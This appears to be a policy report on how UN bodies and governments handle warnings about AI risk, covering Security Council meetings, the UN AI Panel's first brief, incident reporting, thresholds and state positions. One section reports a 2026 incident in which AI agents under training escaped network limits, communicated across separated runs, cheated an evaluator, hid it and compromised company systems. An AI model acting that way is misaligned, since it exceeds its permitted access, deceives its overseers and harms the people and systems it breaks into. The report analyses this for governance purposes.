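The UN Security Council then adopted a presidential statement (United Nations, 2024). Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members and do not oblige states to do anything. In the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (UN Security Council, 2024), members agreed that scientific developments can help the Council maintain peace, which few governments would dispute.

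UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, had made a more practical proposal earlier in the same debate, asking the Council to revive its horizon-scanning dialogues and hold them regularly. Geiss also suggested annual briefings on how scientific developments affect peace and security, with advice from UNIDIR's Futures Lab (UNIDIR, 2024). The Scientific Advisory Board could brief the Council on particular breakthroughs. Warnings would then reach the Council on a fixed schedule, although it could still ignore them.

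The Council has since returned to AI several times, but on no fixed schedule. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, traces the formal meetings on AI back to one that Britain held in July 2023. The United States held another in December 2024, South Korea in September 2025 and France in September 2026. Each country chose the subject while presiding over the Council that month. Counting the Swiss debate, the gaps between meetings have ranged from two to 15 months. Members have also held informal meetings on related subjects, and Security Council Report's *Technologies* page lists one on commercial spyware in January 2025.

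States can find it hard to agree on even a brief mention of technology. On 11 September 2026, the UN Security Council discussed terrorists' growing use of AI and drones. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks over its references to particular groups and its new wording on technology had reportedly been tense.

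States without frontier AI have more influence over the Security Council's agenda than over its decisions. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's 15 members for two-year terms, and because the presidency rotates every month, each elected member presides at least once. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put a subject on the agenda. If three or four elected members agreed to hold a horizon-scanning briefing during their presidencies, the Council would have an almost regular series of briefings without needing a resolution.

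### The UN AI Panel's first brief

On 21 September 2026, the UN AI Panel issued its first brief between annual reports. The brief is a test of how fast an international body can respond to a new danger.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN AI Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

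The Panel published its assessment seven to 12 weeks after the July breach of Hugging Face. That is very fast by the standards of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but it would be far too slow for a company or ministry that needed to protect its own network. A scanning body therefore also needs a way to send a short notice within days.

The Panel also had unusually good information, because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR, the testing organisation, had investigated independently. The Panel had to assess this material and compare it with wider research. The case does not show how fast the Panel could work if a company kept an incident secret.

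Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN AI Panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), all three were present in this incident. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

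The Panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious worry was that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they are doing.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the Panel treats the breach mainly as a technical failure of the model and neglects corporate oversight and liability. It also questions why the Panel chose this case and criticises it as opaque. The first objection is partly unfair, since the Panel calls poor cybersecurity the default interpretation. But the emphasis matters to governments because, if a company failed to guard its tests, a court or regulator can hold it responsible under laws that many countries already have. If the training methods are at fault,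 governments may have to wait for research with no set completion date. A country with no AI laboratory can do little about training methods, but it can require companies that do business there to pay for damage their agents cause.

### Who responded to the brief

Several things happened within a week of the brief's publication, though it probably caused few of them. On the day it came out, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and 22 leaders supported it. The governments also wanted to explore creating an international institution (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

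Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting and reports that, on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face spoke to the Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

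Ministers do not usually assemble at two days' notice, so France had almost certainly planned the meeting before the brief appeared. The Panel gave everyone in the room the same account of the incident. Bengio drew on that account in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, telling members that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them.

At the end of that week, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. US officials had announced the plan before the two presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the agreement does not count as a response to the Council either.

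In that autumn's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. But no rule required governments to respond to the brief, so a state could discuss AI in its speech without explaining whether it would change anything.

### Ways to tie a warning to action

Governments and campaigners have proposed several arrangements that would make a warning harder to ignore.

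| Arrangement | What it adds to a warning | What it offers states without frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed threshold | A decision made before the danger arrives | They can set thresholds for their own banks and hospitals | A badly placed threshold triggers action too late |
| Duty to reply | A deadline and a public answer | They can see and question what powerful states intend | A state can reply and still do nothing |
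| Incident reporting between states | Facts from whoever saw the problem first | They learn of failures they could not detect | Companies and governments may hide embarrassing cases |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A yearly meeting of all UN members | A right to attend and speak | It takes no binding decisions |
| Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks | Shared definitions and minimum safeguards | Ways to bargain as customers | It is still only a proposal |

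#### Agreed thresholds

Governments find it easier to promise action before they know who will have to pay. The UN's emergency fund has used such advance promises in disaster relief. In 2020 it agreed to release money for Bangladesh if a specified flood forecast was issued. When that forecast came in July, the fund paid out about $5 million before the floods peaked.

In a hypothetical example, East African central banks agree that if a free AI tool fools bank staff in at least half of 100 test calls in Swahili, they will stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity within 60 days. A university in the region runs the test every three months. The agreement specifies the measure, the tester and the action, and the banks need no permission from Washington or Beijing.

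Thresholds for the models themselves are harder to set. Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, suggests that countries could treat a model as high-risk once its training takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ computing operations. This measure is practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But the upper end of the range is ten times the lower end, and training a model to the same level of ability tends to take less computing over time. If the requirement halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the threshold.

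*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI, for its purposes, by capabilities and sets no computing threshold. States could use both measures. They could use the amount of computing to decide which developers have to submit a model for testing, and then decide what happens next based on the test results.

#### A duty to reply

In aviation, states already have a duty to answer each other's safety recommendations. Under international rules on accident investigation, a country that receives a recommendation from another country's investigators has 90 days to say what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

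The UN AI Panel's brief presented practices from aviation and other high-risk industries as options for decision-makers and made no recommendations, so governments have no specific proposal to accept or reject. The Panel's secretariat could address this by asking each government, in every brief, which office is responsible for the risk and what the government will change, and by when.

Such a duty would give small states modest leverage. Barbados could not make the United States restrict a model, but it could read the American reply and ask about it in public. Ministries with little expertise could also copy a good answer from a country with similar banks or hospitals. The reply should fit on a page, and neighbouring states should be able to answer together, so that the work is manageable for a government with one official on AI.

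#### Incident reporting between states

Bengio and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both asked the Security Council for better reporting of AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats. Because a prominent critic of the industry and one of its leaders agree on the need for better reporting, it is a plausible first step, though a company may want a narrower definition of an incident than its critics do.

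The definition of an incident will determine which events states hear about. Qiao and colleagues define an incident as an event with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. An agent that breaks into a ministry's network and leaves without taking anything might not count, although other ministries would want to know about it. A shared definition should therefore include intrusions and near misses.

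Few countries are ready for this. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The channel between the US and China connects the two governments that most need to avoid misreading each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the channel excludes the other 191 UN members. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent damages a port in Kenya. China might tell the US immediately if it feared the US would blame it for an attack, but tell Kenya later or never.

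The nuclear industry offers a model for closing this gap. Soviet authorities did not warn neighbouring countries after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify the countries it may affect. The convention leaves each country free to build and run reactors as it likes, which helps explain why states agreed so quickly. A similar agreement on AI would matter even more to countries with few security staff, because a victim may not notice an AI agent copying its database, whereas detectors can pick up radiation.

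States can begin with the networks they already have. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) recommends adapting existing cyber arrangements before creating new ones. It draws on two decades of cyber diplomacy, in which worldwide negotiations have been slow to produce substantial results but smaller, targeted formats have improved practical cooperation. Its survey had only 50 respondents, mostly from Europe and North America, but the advice fits other regions too. The UN opened a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents in 2024, and governments could start using it for AI, which would also give each warning a named recipient.

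#### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue is the only regular UN meeting where every member state can discuss AI governance with the Panel's findings available. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments discuss safety, the shortage of AI skills and equipment in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

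Two days is not much time for so many subjects and speakers. If each of the 193 members spoke for three minutes, the speeches alone would take almost ten hours. The Dialogue is also infrequent, and governments that wanted to discuss the brief of 21 September at the next one would have to wait 224 days.

The Dialogue would be more useful if states had to reply to the Panel's warnings a month before the meeting. The chairs could then spend half a day on the gaps, such as a danger that 80 governments called serious but only five had prepared for. In 2027, the Dialogue will compete for attention with an AI summit in Switzerland in June and with the G20, a group of major economies through which Britain plans to seek a single set of global principles. Of the three, only the Dialogue gives small states the right to take part.

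#### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

The Strategic Foresight Group launched its proposal for a compact in Geneva on the day the first Dialogue opened. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, the compact would cover AI-driven cyberattacks, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. States would keep their own AI laws but agree on minimum safeguards, joint responses and definitions of these risks. They could also keep a register of dangerous incidents.

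In the most original part, countries that buy AI rather than build it would use their government contracts, market size and minerals to negotiate fair deals and keep dangerous models out. Some African governments already have similar ideas. At the General Assembly, the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, and South Africa tied its demand for a role in making AI rules to Africa's minerals.

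Joint purchasing looks more promising than restricting mineral exports. Batteries use far more cobalt than AI chips do, so a ban on cobalt exports would mostly hurt other industries and the exporting country. But if 20 governments refused to buy AI services from any company that would not report incidents to them, a company that didn't report would lose important customers. Neither measure would keep out open-weight models.

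Waslekar also claims that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment, but Argentina appears not to. Its president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that Argentina would not regulate AI preemptively and would limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents.

### States that oppose binding steps

The United States is the most important opponent of binding international rules. In the Council's 2025 debate, it opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to CSIS. In September 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also said that the speed of progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency.

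Russia raised a different objection, telling the same meeting that people must keep control of AI but that each state should set its own controls. Russia also wanted any talks to be between governments and to work by consensus. France, by contrast, called for common rules and a global mechanism within the UN.

Many countries without frontier AI are also wary, mostly because they fear losing access. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and listed health care, education and farming among the things AI could improve. India insisted on each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

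Other states want more international rules. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Barbados argued that AI affects every state and so needs rules that every state has had the chance to shape.

The opponents have some good arguments, mainly against rules about building AI. The talks on the biological weapons treaty show how long binding agreements can take, and a treaty that fixed today's tests in law could be out of date before it came into force. Limits on new models could protect the companies that already have the best ones. These arguments are much weaker against a duty to tell a country that someone else's AI agent has broken into its health database. The United States has already accepted incident reporting in principle by agreeing to the channel with China.

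Narrow bans may also attract wide support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Council that all countries could agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A treaty already covers such weapons, so another ban would add little on its own. Amodei also proposed systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. These would add more, but they would require access that companies and their home governments have so far been reluctant to give.

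To win over governments like Nigeria's and Pakistan's, a scanning body could send practical help along with its warnings. For example, when it reports that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, it could include an offer from the developer to check each country's hospital software with that model. This would reduce the cost of preparing and give those governments access to the technology just as others are asking them to be careful with it.
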